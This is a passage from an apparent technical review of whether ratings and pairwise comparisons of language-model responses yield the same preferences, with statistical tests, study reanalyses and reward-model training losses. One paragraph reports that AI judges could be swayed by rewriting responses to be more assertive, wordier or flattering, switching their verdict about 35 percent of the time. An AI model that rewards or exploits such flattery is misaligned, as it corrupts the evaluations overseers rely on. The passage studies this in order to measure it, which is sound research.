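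The margin has to be set before anyone sees the labels, and it should depend on the decision being made. In the earlier example, noise and rounding alone made the formats differ by about 0.09, which would count as a real difference under a margin of 0.05.

Showing that the two formats are equivalent takes a lot of data. Suppose the margin is 0.1, most pairs are nearly even and labels are independent. With 1,000 pairs and three labels per pair from each format, the equivalence test passes only if the estimated squared difference is negative, which happens about 30 percent of the time even if the formats are identical. Raising that pass rate to 90 percent takes roughly 6,300 pairs with three labels per pair from each format, or 1,500 pairs with six.

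### A design for a new study

A study can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning people to formats and using the same pairs in both. Each pair needs at least two labels per format, and three or more are better. A third group of people should label in one of the two formats as a baseline.

For example, we could divide 1,000 pairs into 40 batches of 25 and recruit nine people for each batch. We randomly assign three of them to compare the pairs directly, three to rate the responses one at a time, and three to a second direct-comparison group, which serves as the baseline. This takes 360 people and gives three labels per pair in each group. All groups work during the same weeks and answer the same question about quality. Each annotator gets a new random order, and raters should not see the two responses from a pair in a row.

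The analyst then shuffles whole annotators between groups, but only within a batch. Everyone in a batch labels the same 25 pairs, so each pair keeps three labels per format in every reshuffle. Random assignment makes the test exact under the hypothesis that the format affects nobody's labels. However, having the same people label all 25 pairs raises the variance of $T$ by a factor of 1.24 when $\rho=0.1$, which increases the difference that the test can reliably detect from about 0.16 to 0.17.

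The two groups who made direct comparisons should differ only by chance. If $T$ shows a significant difference between them, either it is a false alarm, which should happen in 5 percent of such tests, or something is wrong with the assignment, the data processing or the shuffling. The baseline labels can also add power to the main test if the analyst decides in advance to include them.

The baseline is even more useful when one of the datasets already exists. Suppose a developer has old direct comparisons and plans to collect ratings. The developer can also collect some new direct comparisons at the same time and from the same pool of people as the ratings. A difference between the old and new comparisons then reflects changes in people, instructions or time, while a difference between the new comparisons and the ratings reflects the format.

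## What experiments on human ratings and comparisons have found

Several research groups have collected both ratings and comparisons of the same items. Most report error or agreement rates, which are related to $P=Q$ but are not tests of it. The main exception is a test by Rastogi and colleagues on data from an earlier crowdsourcing study.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In that earlier study, from 2014, Shah and colleagues tested the common intuition that ratings contain at least as much information as comparisons, since anyone can sort ratings to get comparisons. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers per task and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers for single items or to compare items in pairs.

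They converted the numbers into pairwise comparisons by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions. Five of the tasks have right answers, so the error rate is the share of comparisons in the wrong order, with a tie counting as half an error. For taglines and search results, which have no right answer, the "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues' 2015 paper reports the same seven tasks with some different numbers.

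| Task | Error in 2014 paper: direct / ratings-derived | Error in 2015 paper: direct / ratings-derived | Median time in 2015 paper: comparing / rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a box filled by a circle | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages of people in photos | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
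| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks in the first version and in six of seven in the second. So the intuition does not hold, at least for ratings that people have converted to comparisons. Extra noise in the ratings would be enough to explain the difference.

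Workers who compared also finished sooner in every task, but they gave half as many answers. In the photo task, a worker either estimated ten ages in 70 seconds or made five comparisons in 31 seconds, which is about 7 seconds per age and 6 per comparison. For taglines, a rating took 34 seconds and a comparison 50. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) cites research in which ratings were cheaper and easier to give than comparisons. The two findings are compatible, because direct comparisons take less time if each rating is used in only one comparison, but ten ratings can also supply 45 overlapping comparisons.

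### The two-sample test on six of the tasks

Rastogi and colleagues applied their model-free permutation test to every task except the circles, because each circle question used a newly drawn circle and so no pair had repeated labels. The other six tasks have 74 items, 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons derived from ratings. With all six combined, the test rejects $P=Q$ with a p-value of 0.003.

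They also tested each task separately. The last column below shows the results of a different test, which compares the two error rates in the 2015 paper and treats the labels as independent.

| Task | Items | Direct labels | Ratings-derived labels | p-value for $P=Q$ | Approximate p-value for equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ages | 10 | 225 | 275 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Taglines | 10 | 305 | 195 | 0.083 | no right answer |
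| Search results | 20 | 630 | 370 | 0.187 | no right answer |
| Piano notes | 10 | 265 | 235 | 0.514 | 0.02 |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 184 | 204 | 0.657 | 0.7 |
| City distances | 16 | 408 | 392 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

Only the photo task's result remains significant after correcting for six tests. The p-values may be slightly too small because Rastogi and colleagues shuffled labels rather than workers.

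Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values by adding their logarithms, gives a combined p-value of 0.015 for all six tasks and 0.35 when the photo-age task is left out. Nearly all the evidence for a difference therefore comes from that task, which used only ten photographs.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats differ more on subjective tasks, because photo ages, taglines and search results have the three lowest p-values. The idea is plausible, and more relevant to language models than anything else in these data, but the evidence for it is weak. If someone had named three subjective tasks in advance, those tasks would have the three lowest p-values by chance one time in twenty. But a person's age is a fact, like a distance or the pitch of a note, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have called the age task subjective before seeing the results.

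### Why the photo and piano results look so different

In the photo task, the test of $P=Q$ shows a clear difference, but the gap between the error rates of 13 and 17 percent could be due to chance. In the piano task, the test of $P=Q$ shows no clear difference, but the gap between the error rates is too large to attribute to chance. These results are consistent because the two tests measure different things.

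Comparing error rates adds up mistakes over all pairs, so it works well if ratings are a little less accurate on every pair, as extra noise would make them. The statistic $T$ doesn't use the right answers and squares the difference on each pair, so it gains no power when the differences all point the same way. If the nine-point gap for piano notes applied to every pair, and the labels were spread evenly over the 45 pairs, $T$ would detect it only about one time in seven. The p-value of 0.514 is therefore weak evidence that the formats agree on piano notes. When the right order is known, comparing accuracy is the better way to look for extra noise.

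Which pairs people saw may explain the result for the photos. Shah and colleagues mention that the comparisons in this task did not connect all ten photos. Each worker made five comparisons covering every photo, and random pairs for 45 workers would certainly have connected them, so the pairs must have been restricted. The simplest possibility is that everyone saw the same five. Each pair would then have about 45 direct labels and 55 derived from ratings, compared with five or six for the piano notes, and $T$ would be much more sensitive.

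If this is right, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of roughly 0.13 between the formats. A difference of 0.28 on one pair of photographs could produce this, even if the formats agreed perfectly on the other four pairs. It would also change the average error by about six points, not far from the four that Shah and colleagues report. The strongest result in the dataset may therefore come from a single pair.

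Ties can't explain the photo result. A program that gave every tie to the second item could create a false difference, and Rastogi and colleagues do not describe how they handled equal ratings. They clearly kept them, because the 500 labels are exactly five for each of the 100 workers. We can estimate the number of ties from the standard deviations in the 2015 paper. A tie counts as half an error, and half-errors vary less than full errors, so a task with many ties has a smaller standard deviation than its error rate would imply without them. By this estimate, ties made up at most about 2 percent of the ratings-derived labels for photo ages, and roughly 13 percent for spelling mistakes, where the test found no difference.

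### The city-distance numbers

According to the 2014 paper, workers got 17 percent of distance comparisons wrong when they compared directly and 46 percent wrong when they gave numbers. With about 400 labels in each format, this 29-point gap should have been easy to detect because it would put $T$ roughly four standard deviations above zero, but the p-value is 0.75.

The 2015 paper gives 20 percent instead of 46, which removes the conflict. $T$ would almost never detect a three-point gap with this many labels. The 46 percent may have been a mistake in the 2014 table, with entries placed in the wrong cells. The same table also gives 46 percent for ratings of spelling mistakes, and it lists 144 seconds for spelling comparisons, which is the time the 2015 paper gives for distance ratings.

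However, another result in the 2015 paper fits the old figure better. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each format, estimated the value of every item from their answers, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the estimated order matched the true one. Kendall's tau is 1 minus twice the share of pairs in the wrong order.

| Task | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, ratings | Share of pairs in the wrong order, ratings |
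|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.277 | 0.129 | 44% |
| City distances | 0.547 | 0.085 | 46% |
| Piano notes | 0.513 | 0.304 | 35% |

For spelling and piano notes, the last column is within about six points of the error for single workers. For distances, single workers supposedly got 20 percent wrong, but the average of five got 46 percent wrong. Averaging should reduce the error unless a few people gave wildly wrong distances that dominated the average. The table may also still use the 2014 numbers. The published figures aren't enough to tell, but the raw data, which Shah and colleagues posted online, could be. Until someone checks, it is safest not to cite the distance task as evidence for or against a difference between the formats.

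These tasks show that people's ratings can be noisier than their comparisons, but they provide much less evidence about whether the format changes which answer people prefer. None of the tasks involves language-model responses, and only two ask for an opinion.

### Ratings and comparisons of language-model responses

Bansal and colleagues studied responses to instructions such as questions and writing tasks. They took 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, and recruited 26 Mechanical Turk workers. Thirteen of them rated single responses from 1 to 7, and the other 13 compared pairs. Four people judged each item, which gave 4,000 ratings and 2,000 direct comparisons. (Zhao and colleagues describe the two sets of labels as coming from the same annotators, but the appendix on data collection says otherwise.)

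Bansal and colleagues combined the judgments of three of the four annotators for each item. Their main result is a table of the preferences that each format implied for the 500 pairs.

| | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 | Comparison: equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: response 1** | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 29.1% |
| **Ratings: response 2** | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
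| **Ratings: equal** | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 40.8% |
| **Total** | 32.0% | 37.1% | 30.9% | |

The diagonal cells, where the two formats agree, add up to 40.6 percent, so the formats disagree on 59.4 percent of the pairs. For GPT-3.5, which labelled 42,000 pairs in both formats, they disagree on 58 percent. The paper's introduction swaps these two disagreement rates. Bansal and colleagues call this an inconsistency problem and conclude that the two formats can lead to contradictory preferences.

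They also asked annotators to explain their choices for a smaller set of pairs. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with a long list of rules. Neither response followed the rules. Three raters gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and three gave the second 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three people who compared them preferred the second, and one of them said the first was "kind of boring in comparison". The raters seem to have checked the response against the instructions, while the people comparing seem to have looked for the more appealing one. A difference like this would matter for a reward model because more labels would not remove it. This is one example, though, and the paper's abstract mentions an opposite case, in which people rated a denser response higher but preferred accuracy when comparing.

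### How often one format disagrees with itself

A disagreement rate of 59 percent sounds high, but we need to know how often two sets of labels from the same format would disagree. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer response A to B in both formats. If we draw one label from each format, they disagree with probability

$$2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48.$$

In this example, labels from the two formats disagree almost half the time even though the formats are identical. Combining three people's labels only slightly reduces the disagreement. A majority of three prefers A 65 percent of the time, so two such majorities disagree 46 percent of the time. Ties increase the disagreement. If 45 percent of people prefer A, 24 percent prefer B and 31 percent call them equal, two single labels disagree 64 percent of the time.

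Showing that $P$ and $Q$ differ requires more disagreement between formats than within each one. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within a format by comparing the fourth annotator's choice in each pair with the majority of the other three, counting half a point if only one of the two labels was "equal". The average score was 62.7 percent. Applying the same rule to the table above gives $40.6+45.0/2=63.1$ percent for ratings against comparisons. By this measure, people who used different formats agreed about as often as people who used the same one.

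The two figures are not quite comparable, because the table compares two labels that each combine three people's judgments, while the baseline compares one person's label with a label that combines three. If 70 percent of people prefer A, for example, a single label agrees with a majority of three 61 percent of the time, and two such majorities agree 66 percent of the time. A fairer baseline might be around five points higher, at 68 percent. The formats may still differ, but by much less than 59 percent disagreement suggests.

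Two studies give similar baselines for other kinds of text. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people compared each of 175 pairs of dialogues. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons of chatbot responses after three days.

| Study | What it compares | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
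| Bansal and colleagues | Ratings with comparisons | 40.6% | 66% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Two people, both comparing | 47.4% | 65% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | One person, three days apart | | 68% |

(The last figure leaves out pairs that people first called about the same, but counts a change to "about the same" as a disagreement.)

These studies used different items and annotators, so a difference of a few points between their results means little. But when neither label is a tie, ratings and comparisons agree about as often as two people using the same format, or as one person labelling the same items again three days later.

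Random noise also explains which pairs disagree, because close pairs produce more contradictions whether or not the format has changed. Among pairs with different ratings, the average rating gap was 1.58 points where the comparisons agreed with the ratings and 1.28 points where they favoured the lower-rated response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called a response much better chose it again 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those who had called it slightly better.

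In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues describe a third set of labels, which they collected by showing two responses together and asking for a rating of each. When they converted these ratings to comparisons, 58 percent disagreed with the original ratings. (They do not specify whether people or GPT-3.5 gave the new ratings.) They attribute the disagreement to people attending to different qualities when they see responses together. But so much disagreement between two kinds of rating also fits the simpler explanation that the labels are noisy and contain many ties.

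### What the human table can show

Cohen's kappa corrects an agreement rate for chance. It is 0 if the labels agree only as often as two unrelated sets with the same totals, and 1 if they always agree. From the totals in the table, unrelated labels would agree on

$$0.408\times0.309+0.291\times0.320+0.300\times0.371=0.331$$

of the pairs. Kappa is therefore $(0.406-0.331)/(1-0.331)=0.11$, which is very low. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two people comparing the same dialogues had a kappa of 0.19, which is also low.

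Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45 percent of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other did not. In another 14.2 percent, the ratings favour one response and the comparisons favour the other. Among the 41.5 percent of pairs where both formats gave a winner, they agree 66 percent of the time, and kappa rises to 0.32. With about 208 such pairs, 66 percent is well above the 50 percent expected by chance, so the two formats clearly share some information about which response is better.

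One difference between the formats does show up in the table. Ratings produced ties in 40.8 percent of pairs and comparisons in 30.9 percent. Because both formats cover the same pairs, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs where one format tied and the other did not. There were about 137.5 pairs in which only the ratings tied and 87.5 in which only the comparisons did. (The halves come from rounding in the published percentages.) The statistic is

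$$\frac{(137.5-87.5)^2}{137.5+87.5}=11.1$$

on 1 degree of freedom, with a p-value of 0.0009. So the hypothesis of equal outcomes fails, because the two sets of labels have different tie rates.

This gap may come from how the two tasks handled ties, so it is not evidence that people form different preferences in the two formats. The tie button in the comparison task read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", but no one told the raters to avoid equal scores. Bansal and colleagues also rounded each average rating to a whole number in their agreement analysis. If they did the same for this table, the rounding created more ties. A different button label or a finer rating scale might remove the gap.

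The p-value also assumes that the 500 pairs are independent, but each format had only 13 annotators, and some annotators call ties much more often than others. If their tie rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two random groups of 13 would have a standard error of about 6 points. The observed gap of 10 points would then be 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

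We can't test $P=Q$ from this table. The choice of "response 1" is arbitrary, so differences between the formats that go in opposite directions on different pairs cancel in the totals. The original labels would be enough, because each pair has four direct comparisons and each response has four ratings. If the same people rated both responses in a pair, the model-free test could reliably detect a root-mean-square difference of about 0.16 between the formats. With 13 annotators in each format, the analyst would need to shuffle people rather than labels, which would lower the test's power.

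### Whether the format changes which model wins

Bansal and colleagues also tested how the choice of format affects training and evaluation. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5 provided both sets of labels because there were too few human labels for training. Alpaca-7B then generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and for each instruction the researchers selected the response that each reward model scored highest. People judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using either comparisons or ratings.

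| How people judged the responses | Gain over Alpaca-7B, reward model trained on ratings | Gain over Alpaca-7B, reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons was 5.9 points ahead of the other reward model when people compared responses, but 0.7 points behind when they rated them. The comparisons therefore showed a clear difference between the two models, while the ratings showed a near-tie.

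If the format did not affect the evaluation, these two gaps would be equal apart from chance, but they differ by 6.6 points. With 553 instructions, the standard error of that difference is roughly three to four points, so the human results are suggestive but not conclusive.

The same pattern appeared in every test where GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. With a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, comparisons favoured the comparison-trained version by 3.4 points and ratings favoured the ratings-trained version by 5.7. The pattern also appeared when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings to comparisons before training, so that both reward models used the same loss, which makes the regression loss an unlikely cause. However, these checks are not fully independent, because GPT-3.5 provided both the training labels and the evaluation. If GPT-3.5 favours certain features only when it compares two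 responses, a reward model trained on its comparisons will learn to favour them too, and will do well when GPT-3.5 compares the responses that the reward model selects.

The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. Alpaca-7B often failed to follow instructions, so many pairs differed in obvious ways. People may weigh correctness against style differently when both responses are correct.

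### Newer experiments with human annotators

Zhao and colleagues had the same 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. For each of five qualities, including composition and brush technique, each expert rated 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 and compared 612 pairs of them. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons in total.

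The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the experts rank the paintings identically. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. With five experts, the average correlation between two experts' rankings was therefore 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

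We would expect part of this from the amount of data alone. A ranking from ratings uses one score per painting and contains many ties, while a ranking from comparisons uses about 24 judgments of each painting. But Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used the same number of judgments in both formats. This suggests that the experts' ratings were noisier, as in most of the Mechanical Turk tasks. It doesn't show that the experts preferred different paintings in the two formats, because an expert could have the same order in mind both times and express it less precisely with five scores.

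This dataset would suit a test of $P=Q$ better than Bansal and colleagues' does, because every expert used both formats on the same items. Swapping the two formats within each expert would give more than 30,000 possible patterns. Each category alone would give only 32, which is too few for the test to reach the 5 percent level.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions matched images, using both direct ratings and comparisons. On average, the comparisons took less time and produced more agreement between people. Eight people are enough to detect a large difference in speed, but too few to learn much about preferences on individual pairs.

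People who compare two items see both at once, and they also answer a different question from people who rate them. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) offers a way to separate the effects of these two differences. It used three tasks: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and ranking two translations side by side. The first two tasks differ only in what people see, and the last two differ in what people have to do. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, people agreed more when they saw the translations side by side. If that holds for error marking too, showing people both responses may be enough to make their judgments more consistent, even if they still score each one separately.

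### AI judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to label responses, and several studies have used AI judges to compare formats. Their results may not hold for human labels.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, the kappa between GPT-3.5's ratings and its comparisons was only 0.06. Two equal scores counted as a tie in the ratings, but the comparison prompt asked for a winner. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie in the comparisons if GPT-3.5's choice changed when they reversed the order of the responses, which happened for 47 percent of the pairs. Much of the disagreement between formats may therefore reflect sensitivity to order. GPT-4 was somewhat more consistent, with its ratings and comparisons disagreeing on 50 percent of the pairs, but that estimate comes from a small sample.

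Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that AI judges were easier to mislead when they compared responses than when they scored them separately. In each pair of responses, they rewrote the judge's less preferred one to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges, four open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, switched to the rewritten response about 35 percent of the time with comparisons and about 9 percent of the time with separate scores.

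This is a real difference between the formats, and it counts against the idea that comparisons are simply the better measurement. But ratings may be stable partly because the scores are too coarse to register small changes. In a second dataset, Tripathi and colleagues made the responses equally good at following instructions. The judges gave equal scores to 85 to 93 percent of the pairs but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons. Equal scores were correct for these pairs, but the same tendency to give equal scores would hide small, real differences in quality between other responses.

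The format also affects more recent models. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash look for errors in translations, either one translation at a time or two in the same prompt, with a separate report on each. All three models were better at ranking translations by accuracy and by fluency when they were given two at once. For overall quality, the ranking score rose from 68.0 to 73.3 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 67.0 to 68.3 for GPT-5.4, and stayed at 65.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models also marked errors more sparingly. Gemini 3 Flash found 33 percent of the errors instead of 39 percent, but a larger share of the errors it marked were real. The order of the two translations made no significant difference, whereas GPT-3.5, three years earlier, had often reversed its judgement when the order changed.

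## Training a reward model once the verdict is in

When a test rejects $P=Q$, the ratings may be noisier than the comparisons, or people may prefer different responses in the two formats. A developer can correct for noise with a small change to the training loss. If the preferences differ, no loss can make the reward model fit both sets, and the developer has to choose which one it should learn.

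### Four ways to use the labels

| Option | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Pool all labels as if they came from one format | An equivalence test shows that any difference is too small to matter |
| Pool them with a separate noise scale for each format | Both formats reflect the same scores, but one is noisier |
| Fit one reward to the direct comparisons and the original ratings | As above, and the developer has the ratings themselves |
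| Keep the formats apart | People prefer different responses in the two formats |

*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* pools ratings and comparisons in the simplest way. It converts the ratings to votes, counting a tie as half a vote for each item, adds the votes from direct comparisons, and fits one Thurstone scale to the total.

If the formats differ only in noise, simple pooling does little harm as long as every prompt has the same mix of formats, because the score gaps all shrink by about the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. An uneven mix does more harm. Suppose all the coding prompts have direct comparisons and all the requests for advice have ratings. In the earlier example with 100 labels per pair, the gap between neighbouring responses was 0.84 for direct comparisons and 0.40 for comparisons derived from ratings. A reward model trained on such labels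 would score coding answers about twice as far apart as advice answers, even if people felt equally strongly about both. It could still pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but reinforcement learning adds up reward over many prompts and would favour improvements in coding.

A separate noise scale fixes this. The loss for a ratings-derived label becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(c\,[r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)]\big),$$

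where $c$ is the factor from the noise-scale test and direct comparisons keep $c=1$. For close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to $c^2$. With $c=0.48$, as in the example, 1,000 ratings-derived labels are worth about 230 direct comparisons.

A large network can fit single labels almost perfectly, so estimates of $c$ from the training labels are unreliable. A safer method is to train on direct comparisons and then, separately for each format, fit a logistic regression without an intercept that predicts held-out labels from the model's score gaps. The slope for ratings divided by the slope for comparisons estimates $c$. A low ratio doesn't prove that noise is the cause, because the slope for ratings also falls if raters prefer different responses.

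A developer can keep the formats apart by training on only one, or by giving the reward model two outputs, one for each format, on top of a shared network. Someone still has to decide which output to use. In the fill-in-the-blank example from Bansal and colleagues, where the raters favoured one response and most of the people who compared the two favoured the other, the developer could not determine which to reward by collecting more data.

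### One loss for comparisons and ratings

Converting ratings to comparisons can waste many of them. When Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings in their training data, 57.4 percent of the pairs came out equal, and a standard comparison loss would have had to drop them all. A joint loss avoids the conversion by using each rating as it stands. Let annotator $a$ give response $y$ a rating $s$ from 1 to $K$. The loss is

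$$L=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\log F\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)-\lambda\sum_{\text{ratings}}\log\big[F(\tau_s-u)-F(\tau_{s-1}-u)\big]+\mu\Big(\sum_a b_a^2+\sum_{s=1}^{K-1}\tau_s^2\Big),$$

with $u=\alpha\,r(x,y)+b_a$, $\tau_0=-\infty$ and $\tau_K=\infty$.

- The sum over comparisons is the usual reward-model loss if $F$ is logistic.
- The sum over ratings penalises the model for giving a low probability to the rating that the annotator chose. The thresholds $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_{K-1}$ mark where one rating ends and the next begins, and training learns them along with the reward.
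- The factor $\alpha$ is the precision of a single rating relative to a direct comparison.
- The term $b_a$ is the annotator's leniency. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of video quality, includes a bias of this kind for each rater when it fits ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons together.
- The weight $\lambda$ is 1 if all the labels are independent once we know the scores. It should be lower if the same people gave both kinds of label, because their errors are then partly the same.
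- The last term keeps the estimates finite. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove for a closely related loss that if the model fits every training label, multiplying all scores and thresholds by a larger number always lowers the loss. Without a penalty there is no best fit.

For example, suppose $F$ is the normal distribution, $\alpha=1$, there is no leniency, and the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If a response has a score of 4, a rating of 4 adds 0.96 to the loss and a rating of 2 adds 2.80. If a second response has a score of 3.5, a comparison that favours the first adds 0.37 and one that favours the second adds 1.18. When $F$ is normal, the noise ratio $c$ for comparisons derived from one person's ratings is $\alpha/\sqrt2$ before rounding.

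If annotators could answer "equal" in the direct comparisons, the comparison term needs thresholds too. Cattelan describes the standard version, which places one threshold on each side of zero and treats any perceived difference that falls between the two thresholds as a tie. The loss should exclude comparisons derived from the ratings, since including them would count the same ratings twice.

Ratings also provide an absolute scale, which comparisons lack. Wang and colleagues report that their regression models' scores usually stay within the 0-to-4 range of the training ratings, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which can only be compared between responses to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed standard therefore needs ratings.

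The same $r$ appears in both sums, so the loss, like *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, assumes that both formats measure one score. If they don't, training still produces a reward, but it is a compromise that depends on $\lambda$ and the number of labels of each kind.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues produced the main matched dataset of its time to compare regression and Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. For each prompt, three to five annotators first rated both responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, and then chose one of six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could also declare both responses invalid.

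For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those three were far apart, and another 22 percent where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The preferences closely track the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between overall preference and the difference in helpfulness. Of the strongest preferences, 93.4 percent were in pairs whose helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points. Annotators also had a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of equally rated pairs, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that preferences can separate responses that ratings can't.

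The 45.5 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because annotators had to choose and the processing then favoured agreement. If two responses are equally good and everyone picks one as "slightly better" at random, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, which counts as a consistent preference. With four annotators, at least three will agree 62.5 percent of the time. With five, at least three will always agree, so every such pair would show a preference. Depending on how many pairs had four or five annotators, chance alone could produce a figure near 45.5 percent.

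The two label sets are not independent samples either. The same person rated both responses and then compared them, with both in view and the ratings fresh in mind. An annotator who wrongly thought response A contained an error would have rated it low and then preferred B, so one mistake would count as agreement between the formats. As with Command A, annotators may also have kept their preferences consistent with their ratings. Both effects raise the correlation, so 0.90 is probably higher than separate groups of annotators would give. Swapping formats within each person would not fix this, because the ratings always came first.

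The question for training is whether the preferences add anything to the ratings. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the better of two responses the higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry on preferences | 91.5 |
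| Bradley-Terry on preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry on preferences | 93.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry on converted ratings | 92.9 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

Plain Bradley-Terry doesn't account for how strong each preference is. The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and it performs nearly as well as regression. Plain Bradley-Terry therefore does worse mostly because it leaves out preference strength, and its results don't show that comparisons are worse labels.

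The combination that reached 93.7 is not a joint loss. The researchers trained a regression model on the ratings and then used its weights as the starting point for Bradley-Terry training on the preferences. The run with converted ratings is the important control, because it has the same two stages without any new labels, and it did no better than regression alone. (A further step, which extrapolated from the regression model's weights past those of the combined model, raised the score to 94.1.)

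These differences are small. With this number of tasks, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among up to four checkpoints from each run. The difference between 93.7 and 91.5 is probably real, but the difference between 93.7 and 93.0 could be due to chance.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues gives clearer evidence that converted ratings are a poor substitute for these preferences. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, the model won 40.4 percent of its contests when trained on the preferences and 32.6 percent when trained on converted ratings, a difference of more than three standard errors. The forced choice and filtering applied to the preferences may explain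 this difference as much as any change in how people judge.

### How much people care about a difference

A Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people agree on it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that these estimates can be badly wrong. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both pairs have a preference probability close to 1, so the model gives them similar score gaps, although the difference in health advice matters far more.

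Whitfill and Slocum (2025) also prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method that learns only which response people prefer on each prompt can always find the language model they would like best. Two people who disagree about which prompts matter most can still prefer the same response on every prompt, so their comparisons would be identical.

One proposed remedy is a cardinal label, a number that records how strongly a labeler prefers one response to another. Five labelers compared pairs of responses and stated how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the other. They made more than 25,000 judgements, which took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than ordinary comparisons. Training then penalises the squared difference between the stated amount and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses.

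After the researchers rescaled each labeler's values, the distribution of stated amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. They count this as evidence against Bradley-Terry, but that model describes repeated judgements of one pair. The distribution here combines thousands of pairs with different true gaps, so it need not be logistic even if Bradley-Terry holds for every pair. The finding is still evidence against treating stated amounts as Bradley-Terry score differences.

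On held-out data, a reward model trained on the monetary amounts predicted them with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on ordinary comparisons. Some of that gap may arise because the comparison model's Bradley-Terry scores are not in units of money. In another experiment, labelers chose between two hypothetical language models that differed on only three prompts. The reward model trained on amounts picked the language model they preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, against 83 percent for the one trained on ordinary comparisons.

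With real training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent, both very low. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 percent). The model trained on amounts did better when larger amounts counted for more (56.7 against 52.8 percent), but worse on purely stylistic differences.

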